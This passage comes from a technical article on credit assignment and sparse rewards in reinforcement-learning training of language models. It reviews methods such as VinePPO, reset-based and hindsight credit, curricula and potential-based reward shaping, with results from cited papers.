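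*How Much, Then Where* (2026) tests the effect of episode length within one environment, ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. It compares giving each action separate credit with spreading credit evenly. Separate credit raised the success rate by 0.4 percentage points in episodes of up to five actions and by 5.6 points in episodes of 21 or more. It removed about 7% of the failures in the shortest episodes and 32% in the longest, so the trend isn't explained by short episodes having less room for improvement, with 94% already succeeding. The figures come from a single random seed, and longer episodes are probably harder in other ways as well.

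Longer sequences can also hurt training by making rewards rarer, a problem separate from uniform credit. In *Target Policy Optimization*, Kaddour (2026) trained small models to reverse a binary sequence and rewarded only perfect answers. GRPO's error rose from 14.5% for sequences of seven tokens to 50.4% for ten. The reward came later in the longer sequences, but it was also rarer, because a random guess has a 1 in 128 chance of being perfect at length seven and a 1 in 1,024 chance at length ten.

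Kaddour's own method samples the same number of sequences, but it first calculates how probability should shift among them and then trains the policy to match those targets. Its error was 6.9% at length seven and 7.4% at length ten. It too scores each sequence as a whole, so uniform credit was not the main obstacle on this task. Kaddour attributes GRPO's trouble to learning too little from the few successes.

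### Measuring value by restarting

Some methods try to assign credit to individual steps by dividing a reward model's score among the tokens, or by training a process reward model to judge each step. A more direct method is to return to an unfinished solution, let the policy complete it several times and count the successes. This is unusually easy with text because the model can resume from any point given the prompt and the solution so far, whereas most reinforcement learning environments can only restart from the beginning.

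Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, built this into PPO. Their method divides each sampled solution into reasoning steps. At the start of every step, the current policy writes $K$ fresh continuations, nine by default, and a verifier checks their final answers. The share of correct answers is the estimated value of that state, and the credit for a step is the difference between the estimates after it and before it:

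$$\hat{V}(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\eta_k), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \hat{V}(s_{t+1}) - \hat{V}(s_t)$$

Here $\eta_1, \dots, \eta_K$ are the continuations from state $s_t$. Every token of the step receives the credit $\hat{A}_t$, and the rest of PPO stays the same. The method uses the continuations only to estimate values and does not train the policy on them. The estimate is right on average even with $K = 1$, and a larger $K$ makes it less noisy.

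In the worked example, nine continuations from just before step 40 and nine from just after the right choice would give that choice a credit of +0.3 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.21. This credit would have the wrong sign in about 5% of cases, compared with 20% for uniform credit. At an irrelevant step, the typical error would be at most 0.24, compared with 0.5 for uniform credit.

This accuracy requires generating much more text. A ten-step solution needs 90 continuations, which together are about as long as 50 complete solutions. Training time increased by much less, because current software generates text quickly. A training iteration took up to twice as long as with PPO for a 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for a 1.1-billion-parameter model. VinePPO does not need PPO's value network, which takes up 112 GB of memory for a 7-billion-parameter model.

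Kazemnejad and colleagues trained both models on MATH and GSM8K. VinePPO reached higher accuracy than PPO, GRPO and three other methods. It matched PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the time with the larger model and a third with the smaller one. Every method trained on 64 solutions per question, but VinePPO also generated continuations that were not counted among the 64, which makes the comparison with GRPO less even. Accuracy improved when $K$ rose from one to three and again from three to nine, but restarts provide no information when the policy never succeeds from any state.

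The measurements also suggest that the worked example is realistic. Most reasoning steps barely changed the chance of success, but a few changed it a lot. In one solution in the paper, the model always finished correctly once a single step had supplied the key insight.

### Why value networks are often poor judges

PPO's value network is supposed to provide the same information without restarts. Kazemnejad and colleagues checked its predictions against estimates from 256 continuations per state. Late in training, 65% of the predictions fell within 0.05 of these estimates, compared with 70–90% for VinePPO throughout training. They also tested whether the network could identify which of five next steps, sampled from the same state, led to the highest value. For most of training, it did little better than chance.

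The network's predictions explained 70–90% of the variance in outcomes, so by this common measure it looked well trained. A network can score well on this measure by recognizing which problems are easy and which partial solutions have already gone wrong. But the credit for a step depends on the difference in value between the states before and after it, which is usually tiny. If the network's predictions for those two states are off by 0.1 in opposite directions, it can assign a credit of 0.2 to a step that deserves none.

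The network's errors also grew towards the end of a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the opening steps resemble its training data closely enough for it to rely on memory, while later steps are more varied. VinePPO's errors shrank because the outcome becomes more certain as the solution nears its end. This certainty also explains much of VinePPO's high accuracy. An estimate from nine continuations is always a multiple of one ninth, so it can never come within 0.05 of a true value of 0.5. VinePPO's estimates could fall within 0.05 of the true value so often only if most states were already close to certain success or failure.

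These results fit DeepSeek's finding that PPO worked much better with $\lambda = 1$, but they do not show that value networks must fail. The networks in this comparison learned from one pass-or-fail result per solution, and a larger network or one trained on more data might distinguish neighboring states.

### Trees and resets

Sampling nine continuations at every step is wasteful if most steps don't matter. One way to avoid this is to use rollouts that training already generates. In *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, Tran, Yao and Yu (2026) arrange all the answers to a prompt in a tree, where answers share a branch for as long as their text is identical. The value of a shared beginning is the average reward of the answers that begin with it.

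Suppose eight rollouts in the worked example are identical up to step 39, then four use the right algorithm at step 40 and four use the other. If three of the first group and one of the second pass, the estimated values are 0.75 and 0.25. Subtracting the overall average of 0.5 gives step 40 a credit of +0.25 or −0.25, close to the true ±0.3. Tran and colleagues' method, TEMPO, adds such corrections to GRPO at the points where answers branch. In tests on mathematics and medical questions with models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, it achieved higher accuracy than PPO and GRPO in comparable time. It can measure a step's effect only where answers happen to share the same text up to that step.

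Another way is to restart from a single point inside a failed attempt. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) presents two versions of this method. Both sample four ordinary rollouts, then generate four new continuations from a point in a failed attempt at the same problem. The continuations form their own GRPO group, in which only the new tokens affect the policy. In Random-Reset Policy Optimization (RRPO), the restart point is random. In Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO), the model identifies the first wrong step in its failed attempt, and the continuations start just before that step.

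In the worked example, 60% of random restarts would begin after step 40, where the model chooses an algorithm. All four continuations would then use the same algorithm and differ only by luck. Restarting at step 40 would let the model choose again in each continuation and would leave the first 39 steps alone, but steps 41 to 100 would still receive the same credit as the choice. Samanta and colleagues prove a more general result for a single update. If a fraction $p$ of the states the policy visits leave room for improvement, knowing exactly which ones reduces the required samples by a factor of $1/p^2$ and increases the guaranteed improvement by a factor of about $1/p$. With one such state in 100, these factors are 10,000 and 100.

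Real models do not always know where the first error is. Claude Opus 4.5 judged the restart points SRPO chose on programming problems and found that only about half came at or before the first error. At least one of four continuations succeeded 28.7% of the time from those points, compared with 16.3% when the restart kept the error.

Samanta and colleagues trained two models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, on 400 olympiad problems and tested them on ten benchmarks. SRPO scored highest on six benchmarks with the smaller model and seven with the larger. RRPO did about as well as GRPO, which suggests that restarts alone help little and that the benefit comes from choosing the right place to restart.

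Some details weaken the case for SRPO. On the olympiad benchmark, which resembles the training problems most closely, the larger model scored 26.0% before training, 25.0% after GRPO and 25.5% after SRPO. Its largest gains were on science and common-sense questions, and some of these varied widely across the three training runs. On programming problems, SRPO reached a given pass rate two to three times faster than GRPO, but the models were trained and tested on the same problems, with different test cases.

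### Credit in hindsight

Restarts are expensive for agents, because each one may require a fresh copy of a website or a file system. Hindsight credit assignment, an idea from 2019, needs only the rollouts that already exist. It compares how likely an action was beforehand, $\pi(a \mid s)$, with how likely it looks once we know that the attempt succeeded, $h(a \mid s, \text{success})$. For a pass-or-fail reward, Bayes' rule gives

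$$Q(s, a) = \frac{h(a \mid s, \text{success})}{\pi(a \mid s)}\, V(s)$$

In the worked example, 80% of successful programs use the right algorithm, which the model picks half the time. The ratio is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and multiplying it by the value, also 0.5, gives 0.8, the true chance of success after the right choice. For the choice of a variable name, the ratio is 1, so the credit is zero.

The formula is exact, but $h$ is unknown. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates it by telling the agent about the successful result and calculating the probability the agent then assigns to each of its past actions. The method, HCAPO, divides this score by the average score over the rollout, multiplies the ratio by the rollout's reward, rescales the result and adds it to GRPO's advantage. With a 7-billion-parameter model, HCAPO raised the success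 rate from 66.1% to 73.8% on WebShop, a simulated online store, and from 77.6% to 91.4% on ALFWorld.

Dividing by the rollout's average instead of $\pi$ can rank the steps in the wrong order. If the other 99 steps of the example were routine actions that the model takes with a probability of 0.99 whatever the outcome, their true ratio would be 1, compared with 1.6 for choosing the right algorithm. The approximation would give the routine actions 1.00 and the choice of algorithm 0.81. HCAPO's gains are large, but they do not show that its ratio measures how much a step contributed. Zhang makes the related objection that knowing the outcome does not by itself separate contribution from luck.

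### When a restart measures cause and effect

Zhang states that to measure how much an action contributed, a restart must return to the same state before the action and run both the action and a stated alternative from there. The two branches must use the same policy for later steps, length limit, verifier and kind of randomness. Under these conditions, the average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of the action's effect.

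That effect depends on the alternative. In the worked example, the right algorithm is worth +0.6 compared with the wrong one (0.8 − 0.2) and +0.3 compared with the policy's usual mixture of the two. Both numbers are correct, but the policy gradient uses +0.3.

For a written solution, feeding the text back to the model nearly restores the state. This differs slightly from resuming the original computation, and Zhang cites work showing that the difference can add noise. Zhang recommends repeating identical restarts to measure how much their results vary. For an agent, the text may omit something important, such as the contents of a database or a web page that has since changed, and a valid restart must restore that too.

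Zhang proves with a small example that records of text, actions and rewards can fail to reveal even whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent uses tool A on half of all days and tool B on the others. Which tool it uses depends on a hidden condition that never appears in the text, and every attempt succeeds. Two different worlds would produce these records:

| | If the agent always used tool A | If the agent always used tool B | Effect of choosing A over B |
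|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | Succeeds every day | Succeeds only on B's usual days | +0.5 |
| World 2 | Succeeds only on A's usual days | Succeeds every day | −0.5 |

No method can tell the worlds apart from the records alone, however many there are. Restoring the hidden condition and trying the other tool would show which world is the actual one.

The example works because the hidden condition affects both the agent's choice and the result. A policy that samples its next token from the recorded text alone does not have this problem, because given that text, its choice is random and does not depend on the hidden condition. The risk is greater when the record omits something that influenced the agent, such as material cut from a long conversation.

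### Does GRPO already assign credit to steps?

Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, dispute the premise that GRPO's credit is uniform. They prove that GRPO is equivalent to a method with separate rewards for steps whenever some rollouts in a group begin with the same text. The shared tokens have the same gradient in each of these rollouts, so only the sum of their advantages matters. If $m$ rollouts share a passage, then, leaving out the division by the standard deviation,

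$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} (R_i - \bar{R}) = m\,(\bar{R}_{\text{shared}} - \bar{R})$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average reward of the whole group and $\bar{R}_{\text{shared}}$ is the average for the $m$ rollouts. The update is the same as if each token of the passage had received the estimated value of that passage as its reward.

In the tree example, if eight rollouts share their first 39 steps, their advantages on those steps add up to zero, so GRPO correctly neither reinforces nor discourages them. At step 40, three of the four rollouts with the right algorithm contribute +0.5 each, and the fourth contributes −0.5. The sum is +1, or +0.25 per rollout, the same credit as in the tree.

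The proof assumes that every token in the group has equal weight, as in many current versions of GRPO, and that each batch of rollouts is used for only one update. It matters in practice only if rollouts share enough text. Sullivan and Koller checked 6,700 groups of six rollouts from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found some step-level structure in 99.8% of them. But a group counts as having this structure if just two of its rollouts share an opening even slightly longer than the one all six share. The amount of shared text matters more, and it rose sharply as training made the model's answers more alike.

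Once a rollout has separated from the others, each of its remaining tokens receives the same credit. In the worked example, the chance that two rollouts make the same 39 choices before step 40 is about one in 550 billion, so GRPO would almost never have a second rollout from the same state. VinePPO would have nine continuations from that state. Sullivan and Koller suggest that the hidden rewards reduce the need for explicit ones, but VinePPO was more accurate in Kazemnejad and colleagues' tests, so extra samples at later steps probably still help.

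Sullivan and Koller also see a flaw in the hidden rewards. Suppose three of six rollouts share an opening and earn 1, 0 and 0, while the other three earn 0.5 each. The rollouts with the shared opening average 0.33, below the group average of 0.42, so GRPO makes that opening less probable even though it led to the best answer. The effect is three times as strong because three rollouts contain the opening. Their variant, λ-GRPO, divides each token's update by the number of rollouts that share the token.

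λ-GRPO's weighting is a trade-off more than a correction. The opening did worse than average in these samples, and counting every rollout equally keeps the policy gradient correct on average. λ-GRPO gives more weight to branches the policy rarely samples, which may help the policy explore. It beat GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons across two small models and five mathematics tests, and reached higher validation accuracy in less than half as many training steps.

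## When no sample earns a reward

All the methods for assigning credit to steps rely on differences in reward. If the policy never solves a problem, every rollout earns 0, so there are no differences to use.

### Why a zero-reward group gives no gradient

Suppose a verifier gives 0 to all $G$ rollouts for a prompt, which makes them a zero-reward group. Without clipping and the division by length, GRPO's update for that prompt is

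$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \hat{A}_i\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_i)$$

Every reward in the group is 0, and so is the mean, so the numerator of every advantage is 0. The standard deviation in the denominator is also 0, but training software adds a small constant to it to prevent division by zero. Every advantage is therefore 0, and so is $g$, whatever the rollouts contain. Dr. GRPO uses the same numerator, so its advantages are 0 too. PPO avoids this problem only until its value network learns to predict failure, at which point its advantages also become 0.

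If no sample earns a reward and training includes a KL penalty, that penalty is the only term left in the update. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that on hard prompts the policy can then drift, or even lose what it had learned.

### How often it happens

If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of $G$ independent rollouts contains no success with probability $(1-p)^G$.

| Success rate $p$ | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
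|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 94% |

Larger groups solve the problem when the success rate is 10%, but they barely help at 0.1%, where a group would need 693 rollouts for a 50% chance of at least one success.

A group in which every rollout succeeds also gives no gradient, because each reward equals the mean. This happens with probability $p^G$, or 85% for 16 rollouts at a success rate of 99%. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) treats groups in which every rollout fails as the more serious case, because the policy has not yet produced anything that an outcome reward could reinforce.

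A dataset's average success rate isn't enough to calculate how many groups will contain no success. *I-SDPO* (2026) notes that the share of all-failed groups is the average of $(1-p)^G$ over the prompts. Suppose a policy solves half of its problems 20% of the time and the other half never. Its average success rate is 10%. For that rate and 16 rollouts per group, the table gives 19% all-failed groups, but the expected share for this policy is 51%.

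Real training sets contain many such problems. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model 32 attempts at each problem in DAPO-Math-17K, a common collection of competition problems, and it failed every attempt on more than half of them. In *LatentRevise*, Guo, Han and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on the English part of that collection. A 1.5-billion-parameter model never succeeded on 46.6% of the problems, and an 8-billion-parameter model never succeeded on 25.8%. Thirty-two failures don't prove that a problem is out of reach, because a policy that solves it 5% of the time still has a 19% chance of failing 32 times in a row.

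### What zero-reward groups do to a training run

In *Train Less, Learn More*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that more than 35% of problems gave no learning signal in training runs with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They also compared two versions of GRPO at a series of checkpoints. The share of problems on which every rollout failed had a correlation of −0.86 with the version's test score, measured relative to the better of the two. But a better policy fails on fewer problems whatever made it better, so the correlation does not show that the failed groups held the weaker version back.

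In Verma's first serious run, described in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (2026), the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps. The task was far beyond the model and the training set had no easier version of it, so every sample in every group failed. The run began to improve only after Verma switched to easier problems. Verma now samples some groups before training and sets a point at which to stop if none contains a success.

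A model can still be learning when its reward is often zero. Verma nearly stopped training a 32-billion-parameter model on hard competition problems because about 70% of its steps had zero reward and zero loss. But the average reward in the remaining steps was 0.48, and the model was learning steadily. A flat reward can also have a trivial cause, as in another of Verma's runs, where the length limit cut off every rollout before it reached an answer.

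### More samples and different baselines

Many training systems discard groups whose rewards are all equal and sample other prompts until the batch is full of useful groups. If 35% of groups are discarded, the policy must attempt about 1.5 times as many problems to fill the batch. Discarding also excludes the hardest problems from training. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) notes that no method of choosing prompts can create a gradient where $p = 0$, and that selection can only move effort to problems that already have one.

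Zhang and colleagues' method, AERO, instead gives each failed problem extra rollouts, two at a time, until one succeeds or the budget runs out. This raised the share of problems with at least one success by 26%. For the rest, AERO replaces the group's average reward with an estimate that is never exactly 0 or 1. After $c$ successes in $n$ rollouts, the estimate is

$$\tilde{u} = \frac{c + 1}{n + 2}$$

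Eight failures give an estimated success rate of 0.1, so each failed rollout gets an advantage of −0.1 before any rescaling, and the gradient is no longer zero. But if the policy cannot succeed at all, every possible rollout gets the same advantage and the updates cancel on average, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline does not change the average update. The estimate can therefore help only if the policy occasionally succeeds. AERO as a whole cut training computation by nearly half without reducing accuracy, but much of that saving came from training on fewer rollouts per problem.

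### An experiment with no successes at all

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) tests whether more elaborate methods can learn from a starting success rate of zero. The task is to find a path through a star-shaped graph. The prompt lists the connections between numbered nodes and names the center and the tip of one branch. The model earns 1 for writing out the exact path between them and 0 for anything else. In the hard version, the star has ten branches of ten nodes each. A model that followed branches without mistakes but chose one at random would succeed a tenth of the time. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never succeeded, so it probably struggled to follow branches as well as to choose between them.

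Prakash and Buvanesh trained this model with four methods:

- Dr. GRPO, with five rollouts per problem.
- VinePPO, which estimates the value of each partial solution from fresh continuations.
- Progress Rewards, which adds a reward for each step that raises the chance of success of a second policy, the prover.
- Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning, which rewards the model for getting at least one of $N$ answers right, in the hope of more varied attempts.

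All four methods ended with a success rate of zero. VinePPO and Progress Rewards took about five times as long per training step, so Prakash and Buvanesh ran them for about five times as long, but both still ended at zero.

The control used stars with three branches of three nodes, which the model solved about 20% of the time before training. All four methods learned this task, and VinePPO needed fewer training steps than Dr. GRPO. A basic fault in the implementations therefore probably does not explain the failures on the hard task, although Prakash and Buvanesh had to write their own code for some of the methods.

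Better credit assignment cannot help when the policy never succeeds. VinePPO fails because a policy that never succeeds from the prompt also never succeeds from any partial solution it can reach. The value is therefore 0 before and after every step, which makes every step's advantage 0. The tree and hindsight methods also fail, because they have no successful rollout to work from.

The other two methods failed for different reasons. Progress Rewards first used a prover based on the untrained model, which never succeeded either. Prakash and Buvanesh then tried two better provers, which solved 65% and 85% of the hard problems. About half or more of the steps then had a nonzero advantage, but the policy still learned nothing and often filled its answers with repeated characters. They suspect that the provers were too unlike the policy, so steps that helped a prover did not help the policy. Best-of-N-aware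 fine-tuning gives failures very large negative weights when nearly every attempt fails, which also made the answers repetitive. A stronger KL penalty prevented the repetition but produced no successes.

### Easier problems first

Prakash and Buvanesh then left Dr. GRPO as it was and changed only the training problems, mixing different kinds of graph in equal shares.

| Graphs mixed with the hard ones | Learned the hard task? | What happened |
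|---|---|---|
| None | No | No rollout earned a reward |
| 5 branches of 5 nodes | Yes | The skill carried over |
| 2 branches of 5 nodes | No | The model often checked only two branches |
| 5 branches of 2 nodes | No | The model looked up the answer directly in the list |
| All three kinds | Yes | Reward reached 1.0 on the whole mixture |

In the two failed mixtures, the training reward stayed near 0.5 because the model solved the easy half and none of the hard half. The medium graphs worked because practice on them raised the success rate on the hard ones from zero to a level at which GRPO works well. One prover trained only on medium graphs, which were stars with five branches of five nodes, solved about 65% of the hard problems.

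A curriculum trains a model on easier problems before harder ones. The model must already be able to solve at least some of the easier problems, and these must exercise the skill that the harder ones require. Difficulty alone is a poor guide to which problems do so. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) prepared a model for a family of programming puzzles about finding a pattern in a colored tape. The model reached near-complete mastery after practicing on other pattern-matching puzzles, but not after practicing on puzzles of similar difficulty that treated the tape as a number.

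Qu and colleagues found that adding easier math problems to training could hurt performance on hard ones. They trained a model on 256 hard problems, either alone or mixed with 256 problems that it solved about 30% of the time. The mixture gave faster progress on the hard problems at first but leveled off lower than training on the hard problems alone. Adding problems with a 60% success rate gave an even worse result. They attribute this to ray interference, in which training keeps improving the policy on problems where it already earns rewards, at the expense of problems where it does not.

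The two results are compatible. The medium and hard graphs require the same procedure, while two competition problems may have little in common. Ordinary training also eventually produced successes on about 6% of Qu and colleagues' hard problems. Easy problems compete with such rare successes for influence over the policy, but the graph task had no rare successes for them to compete with.

### Starting from part of a solution

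Another way to raise the success rate is to start the policy partway through a solution. Zhu and colleagues restarted from the policy's own successful rollouts, which requires at least one success. If there is none, the first part of the solution must come from elsewhere.

In POPE, a method from Qu and colleagues, the prompt contains the problem, a short opening from a human-written solution and an instruction to build on it. The policy writes the rest and receives the usual reward for a correct final answer. Training mixes these guided prompts with the original ones. It never teaches the policy to imitate the human text, so that text only has to lead to a correct answer and need not resemble the model's own reasoning.

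The guidance is useful only if the policy later manages without it. Qu and colleagues found that it did. They suggest that the model often goes back over the hint as it reasons and so visits partial solutions that it could also reach unaided. Once it can finish from there, the original problem requires only that it get that far. POPE made about 10% more of the hard training problems solvable than ordinary training did, with success measured by pass@16. On new competition problems, pass@1 rose from 48% to as much as 58%, and pass@16 from 77% to 83%. By comparison, rewarding randomness in the choice of tokens and training directly for pass@k did not make more hard problems solvable. (Novelty bonuses are another way to look for a first success.)

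The method needs a known solution for every hard problem and a model that follows instructions well. If the model reads the hint but does not go back over it, it might learn to finish other people's solutions but not to start its own.

### Revising failed attempts

All failures earn the same reward, but their texts differ. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes a group of eight rollouts that all earned zero reward. Five ran out of space, four of them without running any code, and the other three rollouts ran code based on the same wrong idea. Several methods use such differences to turn a failure into a success that can be added to the group.

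The simplest remedy uses only the wrong answers. When all eight rollouts fail, Tang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice*, list the wrong answers in a new prompt, tell the model to avoid them and sample eight more rollouts. If earlier rollouts hit the length limit, they also ask for a shorter solution. Any successes replace some of the failures, and the policy learns to produce them from the original prompt. With this method, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 49.0% on six mathematics tests, compared with 44.0% for GRPO. Sampling eight extra rollouts from the original prompt gave only 41.7%, so the gain did not come from additional sampling.

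This method needs no solutions and no stronger model, but it took about 30% more training time and works only for tasks with short answers. It could also reward lucky guesses. If a problem has only ten plausible answers and the prompt rules out eight, a guess between the other two will be right half the time, even if the reasoning is wrong.

Guo and colleagues also use the correct answer. Their method, LatentRevise, takes the first 80% of a failed attempt and adjusts the numerical vectors that represent its tokens. It does this in ten small steps that make the correct answer more likely and the original ending less likely, while the model's parameters stay fixed. The model then continues from the altered text, and the result is added to the training data if its final answer is correct. This produced at least one correct solution for about 40% of the problems that had none.

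Guo and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on only the problems it had failed 32 times. Plain GRPO lowered its average pass@1 on four mathematics tests from 16.1% to 14.7%, while LatentRevise raised it to 18.1% and took 24% more time than GRPO. The altered vectors can simply encode the answer, so LatentRevise keeps each vector within the range of mixtures of real tokens. Without that limit, the trained model scored only 3.8%.

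*When Every Rollout Fails* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger model to make local repairs to an agent's failed runs. The stronger model reads a failed run, chooses where to intervene, and writes three alternative passages, each at most 30% as long as an average run. The original policy continues three times from the end of each passage. It then learns to imitate the passages that led to at least one success, with more weight on those that led to success more often. The continuations also test whether the policy itself can use the repair, which was the weakness of the provers in the graph task.

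On a fixed set of software tasks that the policy had initially failed, it solved 18.9% after training with this method, SPLICE, and 8.1% after training with GRPO. SPLICE also beat GRPO by 2.8 to 9.8 percentage points on standard tests of software repair and web research. Much of this advantage probably comes from the stronger model, which had 122 billion parameters, compared with 8 or 9 billion for the policies. Imitating that model's complete solutions, without reinforcement learning, beat GRPO in three of the four comparisons. SPLICE beat imitation followed by GRPO by only 1.3 to 2.6 points. It also needs an environment that can resume from the middle of a run.

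### Rewarding the fraction of tests passed

Programming tasks allow partial credit, because a program can pass some tests and fail others. Sun and colleagues used partial credit on puzzles from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about machines that sort robots by the colored tapes they carry. They invented a new programming language for the puzzles so that no model could have seen solutions in its training data. In the family of puzzles they studied most closely, a program must accept every tape that contains a certain sequence of colors. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had a pass@128 of 0% on this family, and training it using GRPO with a reward for passing every test did not improve it.

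The successful run had two phases. In the first, the reward was the fraction of tests a program passed. This reward rose for about 100 steps and then leveled off, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test. A partial-credit reward can level off like this because a poor program may pass many tests. For example, a program that rejects every tape passes every test where rejection is correct.

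In the second phase, only a full pass earned a reward. Each training step used 768 rollouts, so a success rate of 0.01% would have given about one full pass every 13 steps. The actual rate stayed below 1% for around 450 steps, then climbed abruptly to nearly 100%. Sun and colleagues call this grokking, a term for sudden improvement after a long period without visible progress. Some abruptness is expected because each success makes further successes more likely.

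The order of the rewards fits the film quotation experiment, in which partial credit helped a model that rarely succeeded and held back models that already did well. The warm-up needs tests that can distinguish bad programs from slightly better ones. It does not always work: on a harder family of puzzles, the fraction of tests passed rose modestly and leveled off, but no program passed them all. Partial credit can also train a model toward the wrong goal, though under some general conditions it leaves the goal unchanged. Verma describes a common failure in which a separate reward for correct formatting rises to its maximum while accuracy stays at zero.

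Sun and colleagues also tried to shorten the 450 steps. Reusing earlier successes in later groups made the jump come sooner but slowed the final improvement. Showing the model which tests it had failed and letting it continue also made the jump come sooner, but it made training less stable.

### When every rollout succeeds

As a policy improves, more of its groups consist entirely of successes. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) describes one response, zero-padding, which adds artificial failures to the group by appending zeros to the list of rewards before computing the advantages. With eight successes and one added zero, each success gets an advantage of about +0.35. Like AERO's estimate, zero-padding cannot show which rollout was better, because it favors all eight equally.

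Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, look for real failures instead. They sampled 128 solutions to each of 7,500 problems from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. The model failed between one and seven times on 2,147 of the problems. For each of these, they cut off a failed solution at a point from which the model recovered about half the time, and trained the model to continue from there. This reverses POPE by using the start of a failed solution to make an easy problem harder.

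The average score on five mathematics tests rose from 40.6% to 44.5%, compared with 40.7% after ordinary training on the same problems. Training on an equal number of new problems of medium difficulty gave 44.0%, so the failed openings were about as useful as fresh data. The method could not use the 2,455 problems that the model solved in all 128 attempts. The model also became better at recovering from a misleading start, but somewhat more likely to abandon a correct one.

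## Adding intermediate rewards without changing the goal

Scoring a program by the fraction of tests it passes is a case of reward shaping, which means adding rewards that guide a learner towards a goal it rarely reaches. The learner can end up pursuing the added rewards instead of the goal. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to ride to a target, rewarding it for riding towards the target but not penalizing it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point, because it earned rewards on the part of each circle that headed towards the target.

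Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give an example in which an intermediate reward changes the best behavior. The agent loses 1 point for every move, earns 100 for reaching the goal, and earns an extra 3 for each move in the right direction. A step forward therefore gains 2 points and a step back loses 1, so an agent with unlimited time does better by going back and forth forever than by finishing.

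### Paying for changes in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of shaping that avoids this. It attaches a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to each state, as a rough measure of how promising the state is. Each move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an extra

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. In Klassen's example, suppose the potential rises by 3 with every step towards the goal. A step forward still earns an extra 3, but a step back now loses 3, so going back and forth gains nothing and costs two moves.

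Ng and colleagues proved that adding these rewards leaves the set of best policies unchanged, whatever potential the designer picks. They also proved that any shaping reward without this form changes the best policy in at least one task.

The proof is short for a finite text with $\gamma = 1$. A rollout passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, where $s_0$ is the prompt and $s_T$ is the finished answer. Each potential in between appears twice in the sum of the payments, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes:

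$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If every finished answer has a potential of zero, the total reward added by shaping equals $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the prompt. The average reward $J$ of every policy therefore shifts by the same amount, so shaping preserves the ranking of all policies, including which one is best. *HarnessMDP* (Yi and Song, 2026) states the theorem in this form for agents.

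Here are two three-step solutions to the same problem, one right and one wrong:

| Solution | Potential from prompt to finished answer | Payments | Sum of payments | Outcome reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.4, 0.6, 0.9, 0 | +0.2, +0.3, −0.9 | −0.4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Wrong | 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0 | −0.1, −0.2, −0.1 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |

The right solution earned more intermediate reward because it looked more promising along the way, but the last intermediate reward cancels all of that gain, so its total is still exactly 1 point higher than that of the wrong one.

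*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that the potential must be zero at the end of a finite episode. Otherwise, the final potential stays in the total as a second reward. This happens in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026), which uses a model's score for reasoning quality as the potential. A bare prompt scores zero, so the shaping rewards add up to the score of the finished response, which differs between rollouts. This bonus may be harmless if it is always too small to outweigh the reward for a correct answer, but the telescoping argument no longer guarantees that it is harmless.

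A learned potential usually changes during training, and sources disagree about whether the guarantee still holds when it does. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* cites a 2012 proof that it holds. *Length Value Model* (2026), which considers a predictor of remaining text length as a potential, warns that the guarantee does not directly apply if the potential changes along with the policy. The terms in the sum cancel if the number added on entering a state equals the number subtracted on leaving it. A potential meets this condition if it stays fixed while each batch is generated and scored, and changes only between batches.

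### Why the payments cancel in GRPO

GRPO compares rollouts of the same prompt, and the shaping rewards add up to the same $-\Phi(s_0)$ for all of them. If the software adds each rollout's shaping rewards to its outcome reward before comparing, the group average shifts by the same constant and the advantages do not change. Potential-based shaping then has no effect on training. In a group where every outcome reward is 0, every total becomes $-\Phi(s_0)$ and every advantage is still 0.

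Dividing by the standard deviation cancels a different kind of bonus. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an extra reward $C$ for every correct rollout in a group. This bonus multiplies both the rewards' distance from the mean and their standard deviation by $1 + C$, so the advantages don't change. In the group of eight that solved 17 × 24 twice, raising the reward for a correct answer from 1 to 1.5 would leave the advantage of the two successes at +1.73.

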